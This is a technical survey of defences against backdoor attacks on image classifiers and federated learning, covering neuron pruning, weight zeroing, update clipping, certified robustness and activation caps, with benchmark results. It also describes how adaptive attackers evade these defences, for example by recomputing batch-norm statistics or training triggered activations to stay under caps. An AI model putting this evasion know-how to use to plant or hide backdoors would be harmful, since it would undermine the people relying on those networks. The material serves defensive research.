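In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared three ways to summarise a neuron's activations: the sum of their absolute values (the $\ell_1$ norm), their Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ norm), and the largest single value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). They used the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on German traffic signs, with a small square as the trigger. The trigger increased the highest values of all three norms, but it increased those of the $\ell_\infty$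 norm the most. This makes sense because a small trigger can produce a high activation in one part of the picture without changing the total much.

The defender reconstructs a trigger with Neural Cleanse, adds it to test images, and removes neurons whose peak activation exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at the highest activation that clean images produce, which was 32.3 in this network, and the defender lowers it as long as clean accuracy stays high. At a threshold of 7, attack success fell from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. A threshold of 6 reduced attack success to 42.99% but lowered clean accuracy by another 3.8 points.

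The attack still worked nearly half the time, so this is a weak repair. The useful thresholds were also far below 32.3, so many of the neurons the defender had to remove weren't extreme compared with what clean images could produce elsewhere in the layer. In later tests on CIFAR-10, peak-activation pruning left attack success between 88% and 100% for six of seven attacks.

#### Values before the ReLU

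Those tests come from *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, a second 2022 paper by Zheng, Tang and colleagues, the group behind CLP. The paper examines the values that neurons produce before the ReLU. For most neurons, these values roughly follow a single bell curve, whether or not the pictures have a trigger. For a backdoor neuron, the values from triggered pictures form a second curve some distance from the first.

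Their entropy-based method is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned. She runs the whole set through the trained network, rescales each neuron's values to the same variance, and computes their differential entropy, $-\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$, where $p$ is the distribution of the values. For a given variance, a normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a neuron whose values fall into two separate clusters should have lower entropy. She removes neurons whose entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations below their layer's mean.

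The batch-norm method is for a defender with only the network and some clean images. During training, batch normalisation stores a mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ for each neuron, and the triggered images contribute to both. The defender computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on clean images and measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

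$$D=\log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

She then prunes as in CLP, using these values of $D$ as the scores.

Suppose a backdoor neuron has a mean of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a variance of 1 on each. If 10% of the training images are triggered, the stored mean is 0.5, the stored variance is 3.25, and $D$ is 0.28. If only 1% are triggered, $D$ falls to 0.012, which would be much harder to distinguish from random differences between small samples.

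Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 2.5% after the entropy method and 3.2% after the batch-norm method, which used 500 clean images. The batch-norm method lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points on average and took 0.39 seconds. Ten clean images were enough for it to remove BadNets, Blend and the clean-label attack. Zheng and colleagues report attack success as high as 8.90%, for an attack that uses natural-looking reflections as triggers, although they also write that both methods brought attack success below 1%. On Tiny ImageNet, the same attack still worked 17.07% of the time after the entropy method and 23.79% after the batch-norm method, while every other attack worked at most 1.6% of the time.

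The batch-norm method depends on statistics that come with the network. A dishonest supplier could recompute them on clean images before release, which would remove the mismatch but probably leave much of the backdoor working. The paper covers only data-poisoning attacks, so it doesn't test this.

#### Weight magnitude and importance

Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning (MNP), proposed by Li, Jiang and Yi, looks for filters whose weights are large relative to their importance for clean images. Networks are usually trained with weight decay, a mild penalty that shrinks weights the network doesn't need, so a filter with large weights is normally important. A backdoor filter has large weights too, but removing it barely affects the loss on clean images. Across six attacks, Li, Jiang and Yi found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of the same importance. MNP should therefore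 spare the large, useful filters that CLP might remove.

The method has three stages.

1. Make the network unlearn the clean images, as in RNP, while also shrinking all its weights. This leaves the backdoor filters relatively large.
2. Give each filter of the unlearned network a mask between 0 and 1, and train the masks to recover clean accuracy while paying a price for every filter kept.
3. Give each filter of the original network a second mask between 1 and 2, and train these masks to enlarge the filters as much as possible without hurting clean accuracy. Filters that matter for clean images get high values.

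The defender adds the two masks together and removes the filters with the lowest totals, 30 of them in the main experiments. The second stage minimises

$$\mathcal{L}+\lambda\sum_j m_j\,\|\boldsymbol{\theta}_j\|_2$$

where $m_j$ is the mask of filter $j$ and $\boldsymbol{\theta}_j$ its weights. Keeping a filter of length 4 at full strength costs four times as much as keeping one of length 1. Unlike the price on masks in Adversarial Weight Masking, this one depends on the size of the weights, which makes MNP's second stage closer to a penalty on outlier weights than the other pruning methods are. It still charges for all filters in proportion to their size, rather than only for outliers, and it changes the masks and not the weights.

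With 500 clean images, MNP reduced average attack success over ten CIFAR-10 attacks to 4.03%. Clean accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. (The paper reports 2.19 points, but its average for the undefended networks doesn't match the individual results.) RNP's individual results in the same tests average 5.8%, not the 7.60% the paper prints, so MNP's advantage over it is fairly small. MNP was less effective against DFST, leaving 20.40% attack success, and took 87 seconds compared with 71 for RNP.

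Unlike CLP, MNP includes a test for whether the network has a backdoor. The defender measures how strongly the size of filters is related to their importance, before and after unlearning. Unlearning should make this relationship much weaker in a backdoored network but not in a clean one. The test was right 98% of the time on average over six attacks, compared with 51.33% for Neural Cleanse.

Li, Jiang and Yi acknowledge that MNP works less well when the attacker poisons few images. With 250 poisoned images instead of 5,000, the ordinary BadNets attack still worked 10.40% of the time after MNP, and clean accuracy fell from 92.35% to 85.76%. The version of BadNets that labels each class as the next was weaker before MNP, working 63.51% of the time, but MNP only reduced that to 44.38%.

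## Limits on weights and activations

CLP removes a whole channel when its weights are unusually strong for its layer. A defender can instead keep the channel and limit only its extreme weights or activations. Researchers developed several of these limits for federated learning. In each round, the server sends out the current model, the clients train it on their own data and return the changes to its weights, and the server adds the average change to the model. The server can't see the clients' data, so a malicious client can return a change that contains a backdoor.

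In 2020, Wu and colleagues studied this problem with a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Most of their experiments had ten clients, one of them malicious, and each client had images of only three digits. The malicious client stamped a pattern of a few pixels on some of its images and labelled them with a digit of its choice. It also enlarged its changes before returning them, because averaging with the honest clients' changes would otherwise dilute them.

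### The majority argument

Wu and colleagues assume that more neurons support the correct label than the attacker's label. If so, a backdoor can win only if its few neurons have extreme weights or receive extreme inputs. For example, suppose that on a triggered picture of a 9, $n_c$ clean neurons each add $w$ to the score for "9", and $n_b$ backdoor neurons each add $v$ to the score for "1". The attack succeeds only if

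$$n_b\,v > n_c\,w,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{v}{w}>\frac{n_c}{n_b}$$

For 2 backdoor neurons to outweigh 40 clean ones, each has to contribute more than 20 times as much as a clean neuron. If there are 40 backdoor neurons, each only has to contribute slightly more than a clean one, so the argument doesn't apply to a backdoor that uses many neurons.

The defence normalises the pictures, which rules out extreme inputs to the network, and then limits the weights in the last convolutional layer. The server computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the weights in that layer and applies the rule

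$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w & \text{if } |w-\mu|\le \Delta\,\sigma\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The server chooses $\Delta$ by starting with a large value and lowering it until accuracy on a small validation set drops too far.

Later papers often group this rule with clamping, but it sets extreme weights to zero instead of to the nearest limit. If $\mu=0$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\Delta=3$, a weight of 0.29 is unchanged and a weight of 0.31 becomes 0. This damages a backdoor that depends on extreme weights more than clamping would, but it also does more damage to any ordinary feature that depends on them.

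### Narrow and wide networks

Wu and colleagues first applied the rule alone to a small network with 8 neurons in its first convolutional layer and 16 in its second. They tried 18 backdoors, nine that turned a 9 into another digit and nine that turned another digit into a 9. Zeroing between 18 and 38 weights cut the attack success rate from over 99% to 3.2% on average, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.1% and 98.6%. The highest attack success rate after zeroing was 19.3%, for the backdoor that turned a 1 into a 9.

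They then tried a network with 20 and 50 neurons in the same two layers, and the rule didn't reduce attack success. They attribute this to the wider network's many redundant neurons, which together can carry the backdoor with ordinary weights. This is the case where $n_b$ is large and the majority argument no longer applies.

This is a serious problem for the rule, because a network with 50 neurons in a layer is still tiny. A ResNet-18 has thousands of neurons, so a backdoor could presumably spread across far more of them.

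Pruning alone also gave mixed results in the wider network. Each client ranked the network's neurons by how dormant they were on the client's own data, and the server either averaged these rankings or had each client vote on which neurons to remove. Attack success fell below 10% for 5 of the 18 backdoors with average ranks and for 7 with votes. In every other case it stayed above 97%, even though the server had removed at least 30 of the 50 neurons.

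Which neurons the server removed mattered more than how many. For the backdoor that made the model classify a 1 as a 9, pruning by average rank and pruning by vote both removed 38 neurons, but the attack success rate was 99.9% with average ranks and 0.3% with votes.

### Pruning and zeroing together

The two operations work much better together. In one test on the wider network, with a five-pixel trigger, pruning 34 neurons left attack success at 100%. Zeroing 138 of the remaining weights then reduced it to 1.4%. So pruning can make the rule more effective even when it has no visible effect on the backdoor itself, which supports the explanation about redundant neurons. However, with $\Delta$ fixed at 3, about a third of attacks still succeeded for two of the other four triggers in this test.

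Pruning may also help simply by tightening the limit. If the zeros it leaves count towards the layer's standard deviation $\sigma$, removing 30 of 50 neurons shrinks $\sigma$ to about 63% of its old value. A limit of three standard deviations would then be as strict as a limit of 1.9 standard deviations was before pruning.

The table gives average results on two harder datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, one client in ten was malicious. On CIFAR-10, four of the ten clients were malicious, and each trained on a different part of the trigger. In the last row, the clients fine-tuned the pruned network before the server zeroed the extreme weights.

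| Stage | Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Attack success, Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.1% | 99.7% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Pruning | 82.8% | 23.6% | 71.9% | 46.6% |
| Pruning, then zeroing | 82.5% | 1.9% | 71.1% | 13.0% |
| Pruning, fine-tuning, then zeroing | 86.4% | 6.4% | 71.5% | 32.7% |

Zeroing lowered clean accuracy only slightly. On Fashion-MNIST, pruning caused 5.3 of the 5.6 points lost. On the same dataset, zeroing cut the attack success rate from 93.6% to 0.2% for one backdoor that had survived pruning.

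Fine-tuning is riskier here than when one defender repairs a network with trusted data, because the malicious clients take part and can train the backdoor back in. On MNIST, the final zeroing step countered this, and fine-tuning gave better results on both clean accuracy and attack success. But on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy by only half a point and more than doubled attack success, so the server would have done better without it.

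An attacker who knows about the rule could remove extreme weights from its own model during training. Wu and colleagues tried this and report that federated pruning still weakened the attack considerably. They suggest that a backdoor without extreme weights has to use dormant neurons, which pruning removes. They also tried attackers that put the backdoor into neurons needed for clean images, and found that this had almost no effect on the defence. An attacker who did both, using ordinary weights in neurons needed for clean images, would be a harder test.

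### Clipping the clients' updates

The server can also act during training, before a backdoor has entered the model. A common way is to clip each client's update, meaning the whole list of weight changes it returns. If the update is $\mathbf{u}$ and the limit is $M$, the server uses

$$\frac{\mathbf{u}}{\max\big(1,\;\|\mathbf{u}\|_2/M\big)}$$

Norm clipping leaves an update shorter than $M$ unchanged and shrinks a longer one to length $M$ without changing its direction. This is true clamping, but of the whole update's length rather than of single weights. With $M=3$, an update of (0.3, 0.4, 12) becomes roughly (0.07, 0.1, 3). The third change is still 30 times as large as the second, so norm clipping limits a client's total influence without removing outliers.

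Norm clipping works against model replacement. If the server averages 30 equal clients, an attacker who wants to move the model from $\mathbf{w}$ to $\mathbf{w}^*$ can send $30(\mathbf{w}^*-\mathbf{w})$. Averaging divides this by 30, so if the honest updates are small, the new model is close to $\mathbf{w}^*$. The attacker's update has an unusually large norm. If the server limits each update's norm to 3, the attacker can move the model by at most 0.1 per round.

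Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, tested clipping together with random noise, both of which others had introduced to protect clients' privacy. The combination stopped their backdoor only when the limits were so low and the noise so strong that accuracy on the main task fell greatly. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did.

A year later, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, treated each person as a client, and picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s only when they came from certain writers, so the trigger was a person's handwriting rather than an added pattern. Sun and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the limit and trained within it.

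Most honest updates had norms below 2. With one attacker in every round, limiting the norm to 3 stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 didn't stop the backdoor, but adding a little noise as well weakened the attack further and slightly reduced accuracy.

The result may have been better partly because the honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, which let them undo some of the attacker's work. Even without a defence, the attack became much weaker when fewer than 1% of the clients were malicious. Because the limit applies to each round separately, an attacker who takes part often can add up many small changes. Sun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who planned over several rounds could do better, and gave no method for choosing the limit.

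Later tests suggest that the right limit depends on the task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a limit of 10 cut the success of a CIFAR-10 backdoor from 90% to 26% without hurting the main task, and a limit of 5 with some added noise cut it to 16%. The same approach did much less on text. With a limit of 10, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked between 60% and 70% of the time.

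### A certificate from clipping and noise

None of these limits comes with a guarantee. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a form of server-side clipping that has one for attacks up to a certain size.

1. In each round, average the clients' updates as usual and add the result to the model.
2. If the list of all the model's parameters is longer than a limit $\rho_t$, shrink it to that length.
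3. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every parameter, and send the noisy model to the clients. Skip this step in the last round.
4. After training, make 1,000 noisy copies of the final model. For each test picture, return the label that most copies give.

Unlike Sun and colleagues, who clip each update, Xie and colleagues clip the whole model.

The certificate applies to one test picture at a time. It guarantees that the vote gives the same label as it would have without the attack, provided the attackers changed each poisoned training example by less than a certain distance, called the certified radius. The label may still be wrong, because the vote could have been wrong without the attack too.

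The proof treats the clean model and the attacked model, after the noise, as two overlapping clouds of possible models. The closer the centres of the clouds are relative to the noise, the harder it is to tell them apart. Clipping and noise in later rounds can only bring the clouds closer together, as long as the clients behave honestly in those rounds. If the clouds are close enough and the winning label has a clear lead, the winner must be the same for both. This gives the radius

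$$\mathrm{RAD}=\sqrt{\frac{-\log\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)\;\sigma^2}{2R\,L^2\,\sum_{i=1}^{R}a_i^2\;\prod_{t}\big(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1\big)}}$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and $\sigma$ is the noise in the round of the attack. Each of the $R$ attackers has a strength $a_i$, which is the product of its weight in the average, the factor by which it enlarges its update, its number of training steps, its learning rate, and the poisoned share of its data. $L$ limits how quickly the training gradient can change when an example changes. The product in the formula runs over the rounds after the attack, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

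In the MNIST experiments, one of the 20 clients was an attacker that enlarged its update tenfold, and the backdoor's size was only 0.1. If the winning label has 70% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the certificate would then cover turning one black pixel white (a change of 1) but not two (a change of 1.41). If the attacker enlarged its update twentyfold instead, the radius would halve. The server has to assume values for these quantities, but a real attacker chooses them.

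The certificate also needs strong assumptions. The training loss must be convex and smooth, which isn't true of networks with hidden layers, so Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a model with a single layer. All the attackers must attack in the same round and behave honestly afterwards. The attack changes the picture and gives it a false label, but the value of $L$ in the experiments accounts only for the change to the picture.

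In theory, the radius grows without limit as honest training continues, because every later round multiplies the denominator by a factor below 1. In the experiments, however, extra rounds didn't increase the largest radius. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems with $\Phi$, but the settings are a more basic obstacle. On MNIST, $\rho_t$ was at least 2 and $\sigma_t$ was 0.01, so their ratio was at least 200. The factor $2\Phi(200)-1$ is so close to 1 that no realistic number of rounds would noticeably increase the radius. To bring the factor down to 0.68, the noise on each parameter would have to be as large as the limit on the length of the whole model, which would destroy what the model had learned.

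Weaker noise involves the same trade-off, since increasing it enlarges the radius but lowers accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a newer attack and found that noise strong enough to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half.

### Why triggers can produce large activations

A cap on a neuron's output applies to the sum of its weighted inputs, so it can stop even a backdoor that combines many ordinary weights, such as twenty weights of 0.2 in a hypothetical neuron.

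Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, explain why triggers should cause large activations. (This is a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse.) Pictures of birds vary a lot, but the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, so the network learns it too well and responds to it too strongly. They support this with a short calculation for a linear model, in which the score for class $c$ on picture $\mathbf{x}$ is $\mathbf{w}_c^\top\mathbf{x}$. Suppose that after training, the correct label beats every other label by at least $\tau$ on all training pictures, counting the attacker's labels as correct for the poisoned ones. For a clean picture $\mathbf{x}$ of class $s$, and the same picture with a trigger $\mathbf{v}$ and the target label $t$, this means

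$$(\mathbf{w}_s-\mathbf{w}_t)^\top\mathbf{x}\ge\tau,\qquad(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s)^\top(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v})\ge\tau$$

Adding the two gives

$$(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s)^\top\mathbf{v}\ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the true class's lead and then build an equal lead for the target. This resembles the majority argument, but the conclusion is weaker. The trigger's total effect must be large, but it can come from one extreme weight or from thousands of ordinary ones. In a deep network, it could also come from many neurons that each respond a little more than usual, with no single extreme activation.

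### Setting the caps

A cap replaces a neuron's output $h$ with $\min(h, z)$. The difficulty is choosing $z$ for thousands of neurons, since the defender has only clean images and a cap that is too low damages ordinary features. The 2022 method, called MMBM, starts with caps so high that they have no effect and lowers them by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|\,|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{Y}}\big[\bar f_c(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{Z})-f_c(\mathbf{x})\big]^2+\lambda\sum_{l}\|\mathbf{z}_l\|_2$$

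Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the defence data, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of labels, $f_c$ is the original network's score for label $c$, and $\bar f_c$ is the capped network's score. $\mathbf{Z}$ contains all the caps, and $\mathbf{z}_l$ contains those for layer $l$. The first term keeps the scores on clean images close to their original values, and the second pushes the caps down. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs to keep accuracy on the defence data above a chosen level, such as 95%.

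The second term treats all caps alike, whether or not they limit a backdoor. A year later, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, replaced it with one that measures how confident the capped network can become:

$$\frac{\lambda}{J\,|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{Y}}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_{\mathbf{x}_{jc}}\Big[\bar f_c(\mathbf{x}_{jc};\mathbf{Z})-\max_{k\ne c}\bar f_k(\mathbf{x}_{jc};\mathbf{Z})\Big]$$

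For every label $c$, the algorithm starts from $J$ random images and alters them to maximize the lead of $c$ over the other labels. It then adjusts the caps to reduce these leads, and searches for new images every few steps. A backdoor should give its target label an unusually large lead, so reducing the leads adjusts the caps that matter for the backdoor, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target. This version, called MMAC, uses one cap for each channel.

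A further version, MMDF, runs each picture through both the original network and the capped one. If capping reduces the winning label's lead by an abnormal amount, the defender treats the picture as containing a trigger. She can then reject it or use the capped network's highest-scoring label other than the one the original network chose.

### Results on six attacks

The table gives the attack success rates that Wang and colleagues report for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The three capping methods used 50 clean images and Fine-Pruning used 500, apparently for each class. The chessboard trigger changes every pixel by an amount too small to see.

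| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | MMBM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.26% | 55.53% | 81.77% | 26.19% | 0.45% |
| BadNets | 99.41% | 86.49% | 1.49% | 2.21% | 0.09% |
| Blended patch | 95.08% | 84.44% | 3.45% | 4.00% | 1.24% |
| WaNet | 96.25% | 0.37% | 9.85% | 4.24% | 2.66% |
| Input-aware | 94.26% | 4.09% | 1.57% | 1.70% | 3.37% |
| Clean-label | 94.13% | 13.81% | 1.79% | 1.74% | 0.01% |

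Caps worked well against every attack except the chessboard. That trigger raised the network's activations only slightly above those of clean images, so caps high enough to leave clean images unaffected also left much of the backdoor intact. With MMAC, attack success averaged 26.19% across networks with a standard deviation of 36 points, so MMAC must have repaired some networks well and others badly. Attack success was higher, at 57.96%, when the chessboard backdoor applied to images from only one class.

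MMAC lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 to 3.3 points in the attacked networks and by 3.9 points in networks with no backdoor. A defender who isn't sure whether a network has a backdoor would have to accept that loss. The capped networks gave the correct label to between 82% and 86% of triggered pictures for five of the attacks, but to only 52% for the chessboard attack.

The new objective mainly helps against the chessboard and WaNet attacks. On the other four attacks, MMBM did about as well and took 25 seconds per network, compared with 274 for MMAC, which spends much of its time searching for confident pictures. MMDF has the lowest rates for most attacks, but it doesn't repair the network. Whenever it flags a picture, it rules out the original network's label, so a flagged attack can't succeed. The defender has to run two networks on every picture, and if MMDF flags a clean picture that the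 original network labelled correctly, the picture gets a wrong label.

MMAC showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and German traffic signs. With five clean images, again apparently for each class, it reduced the success rate of patch and blended triggers to at most 4%. The chessboard trigger still worked 26.6% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 19.1% on traffic signs.

The caps described so far limit activations only from above, which is enough for ReLU. LeakyReLU lets through a fraction of each negative value, so a trigger can cause extreme activations in both directions. When Wang and colleagues added lower limits to a network that uses LeakyReLU, attack success fell to 4.77%.

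MMAC was also tested against an attacker who controls training and knows the defence. The attacker repeatedly computes the caps that MMAC would choose and trains the network to keep activations on triggered inputs below them. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the attacker prioritises this goal.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attack success after MMAC | Attack success after MMDF |
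|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.03% | 2.48% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 88.68% | 15.76% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 82.33% | 39.40% | 5.57% |
| 10 | 77.77% | 53.08% | 2.28% |

The attacker can defeat MMAC about half the time, but clean accuracy then falls so far that a user would probably reject the network. At $\beta=1$, though, clean accuracy is less than 3 points below that of an ordinary clean network, and the attack still works about one time in six. This test used only the BadNets trigger. An attacker who started with a trigger like the chessboard, which already produces activations close to clean ones, might lose less accuracy.

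### Caps without trusted data

MMBM and MMAC both need clean images. *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) presents a three-step method for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images in it are clean.

1. Compute the network's loss on every training image and keep the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in total. The loss is the average of ordinary cross-entropy and a reversed version of it, which copes better with false labels.
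2. Use these images as the defence data to set caps with the MMBM objective.
3. Fine-tune only the last layer of the capped network on the same images. Part of the fine-tuning loss rewards giving the same answer when an image is flipped or its brightness changes.

The first step relies on clean images having a lower loss than poisoned ones. This is questionable, because networks learn triggers easily and may label poisoned images very confidently. The risk is greatest in the target class. If an attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, about half of the images with the target label carry the trigger. Any poisoned images mistaken for clean ones would weaken the defence, since the MMBM objective would favour preserving the network's response to them and keeping the caps high enough for the trigger to work.

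The selection nevertheless seems to have worked. The table compares results at 10% poisoning for MMBM, which had separate clean data, and for PAD-FT before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | MMBM | PAD-FT, caps only | PAD-FT, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 93.79%, 91.82% | 28.07%, 87.33% | 28.13%, 83.28% | 6.62%, 85.34% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 99.76%, 93.69% | 29.11%, 84.57% | 28.47%, 82.97% | 6.56%, 83.40% |
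| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 96.93%, 90.57% | 20.20%, 84.38% | 20.18%, 84.84% | 8.92%, 86.86% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 85.95%, 67.19% | 0.15%, 59.88% | 0.21%, 62.03% | 0.14%, 57.03% |
| CIFAR-100, Blend | 99.44%, 69.43% | 0.45%, 60.05% | 0.44%, 62.90% | 0.29%, 50.56% |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 100.00%, 71.10% | 0.70%, 58.30% | 0.69%, 62.36% | 0.47%, 54.94% |

Each cell gives attack success and then clean accuracy. Caps from self-selected images left almost the same attack success as caps from trusted images, so a defender with the training set may not need separate clean data for this step. But when Xu and colleagues increased the selection towards 6,000 images, attack success eventually rose and clean accuracy fell, probably because more poisoned images got in.

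On CIFAR-10, caps alone left attack success between 20% and 29%, and much of the final result came from fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, caps alone reduced attack success below 1%. Fine-tuning barely reduced it further and lowered clean accuracy by another 5 to 12 points, so the defender would have done better to skip it.

MMBM's CIFAR-10 results are also much worse here than those its designers published, with 28.07% attack success on BadNets compared with 1.49%. Xu and colleagues used a closely related network and BackdoorBench's default attack settings, so neither the network nor the type of attack is very different. With 5% poisoning instead of 10%, MMBM left 11.33% attack success. Caps seem to depend on details of the attack that a defender wouldn't know.

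## Independent tests and larger models

Activation caps did much worse in Xu and colleagues' tests than in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, and ANP did much worse in Lin and colleagues' tests than in Wu and Wang's. Both retests came from researchers presenting a new defence, who had little incentive to find the best settings for the old one. Benchmarks reduce this problem by running many defences under the same conditions, but they don't remove it, since the team behind BackdoorBench also designed several of the defences in it.

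### BackdoorBench

The latest edition of BackdoorBench, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2025, contains 20 attacks and 32 defences. The main experiments run 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, with five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% of the training data. They use four networks: PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, a newer convolutional design called ConvNeXt-tiny, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The benchmark has 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations. Some may be missing because ANP and the two methods based on pre-activation values need batch normalisation, which ConvNeXt and ViT don't use.

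The analysis covers Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse, ANP, CLP and the two pre-activation methods. It omits RNP, which is one of the 32 defences. None of the 32 limits extreme weights or caps activations, so there is hardly any independent evidence on clamping beyond Xu and colleagues' disappointing result.

To compare defences, Wu and colleagues combine attack success and clean accuracy into a single score, the defence effectiveness rate:

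$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}})+1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and completely removing a backdoor that always worked scores 1 if clean accuracy doesn't fall. A defence that ruins the network can still score higher than doing nothing. For example, a defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 0% and clean accuracy from 93% to 10% scores 0.585.

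Most defences scored well against BadNets, but Blend, an equally old attack, was much harder to remove on all four datasets. Most defences also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four.

The poisoning rate affected the defences differently. With CLP, attack success mostly rose as the attacker poisoned more images. Part of this rise reflects a stronger attack, because attack success also rose without any defence. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning also involves more neurons in the backdoor, making it harder to prune them all. This fits CLP's pruning rule, because several backdoor channels in one layer can push the limit above their own scores.

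With Fine-Pruning, attack success rose at first and then fell sharply at the highest poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues studied this pattern using ordinary fine-tuning on a clean-label attack. At 5% poisoning, the network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so further training was likely to change its weights only slightly. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its activations much more. Heavy poisoning therefore makes Fine-Pruning more effective and CLP less effective, but a defender who has only the finished network doesn't know how many images the attacker poisoned.

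ANP did fairly well at all five poisoning rates, except against a few attacks. Against the clean-label attack with a wave pattern, it removed 328 neurons at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%, which suggests that heavier poisoning makes more neurons sensitive.

The amount of defence data also favours some methods over others. In BackdoorBench, Fine-Pruning uses 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. That probably helps it, since it needs more clean images than ANP does. Extra images sometimes made RNP worse.

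### Larger datasets and unattacked networks

Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run.

The study's own experiments covered 16 defences and five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and included tests of the defences on networks without a backdoor. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

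The study's 16 defences do not include Fine-Pruning, ANP, RNP, CLP, weight limits or activation caps, and Neural Cleanse is included only as a detector. The study therefore can't rank the pruning methods, but it does show how much a defence's results can depend on the test conditions.

The table gives average results on CIFAR-100 for four of the defences. I-BAU looks for patterns that cause mistakes on many images and trains the network to resist them, so it is similar to Adversarial Weight Masking. NAD fine-tunes the network with guidance from a copy that has already been fine-tuned. PDB plants a harmless backdoor of its own during training, and Metasift tries to pick out clean images from a poisoned dataset.

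| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |

At 0.5% poisoning, Metasift has the lowest attack success rate of the four defences and PDB has the highest. Their positions are reversed at 20%, so a paper that tested only one rate could recommend either defence, depending on the rate.

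The first column, which covers networks without a backdoor, is more worrying because most users who run a defence will probably have such a network. Without a defence, the four networks average about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. I-BAU halves this, and Metasift leaves a network that is almost useless. Zheng and colleagues, for example, didn't measure this loss for CLP.

On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defence that worked, with about 71% clean accuracy and almost no attack success. On unattacked networks, I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to 1.2% and NAD reduced it to 0.1%. Attack success after NAD averaged 50% on these networks even though they had no backdoor, perhaps because each ruined network gave every picture the same label, and in half the runs that label happened to be the target.

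Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using the BadNets attack on a ResNet-18 at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied a lot between runs for more than half of them. Small differences between defences tested only once may therefore be noise.

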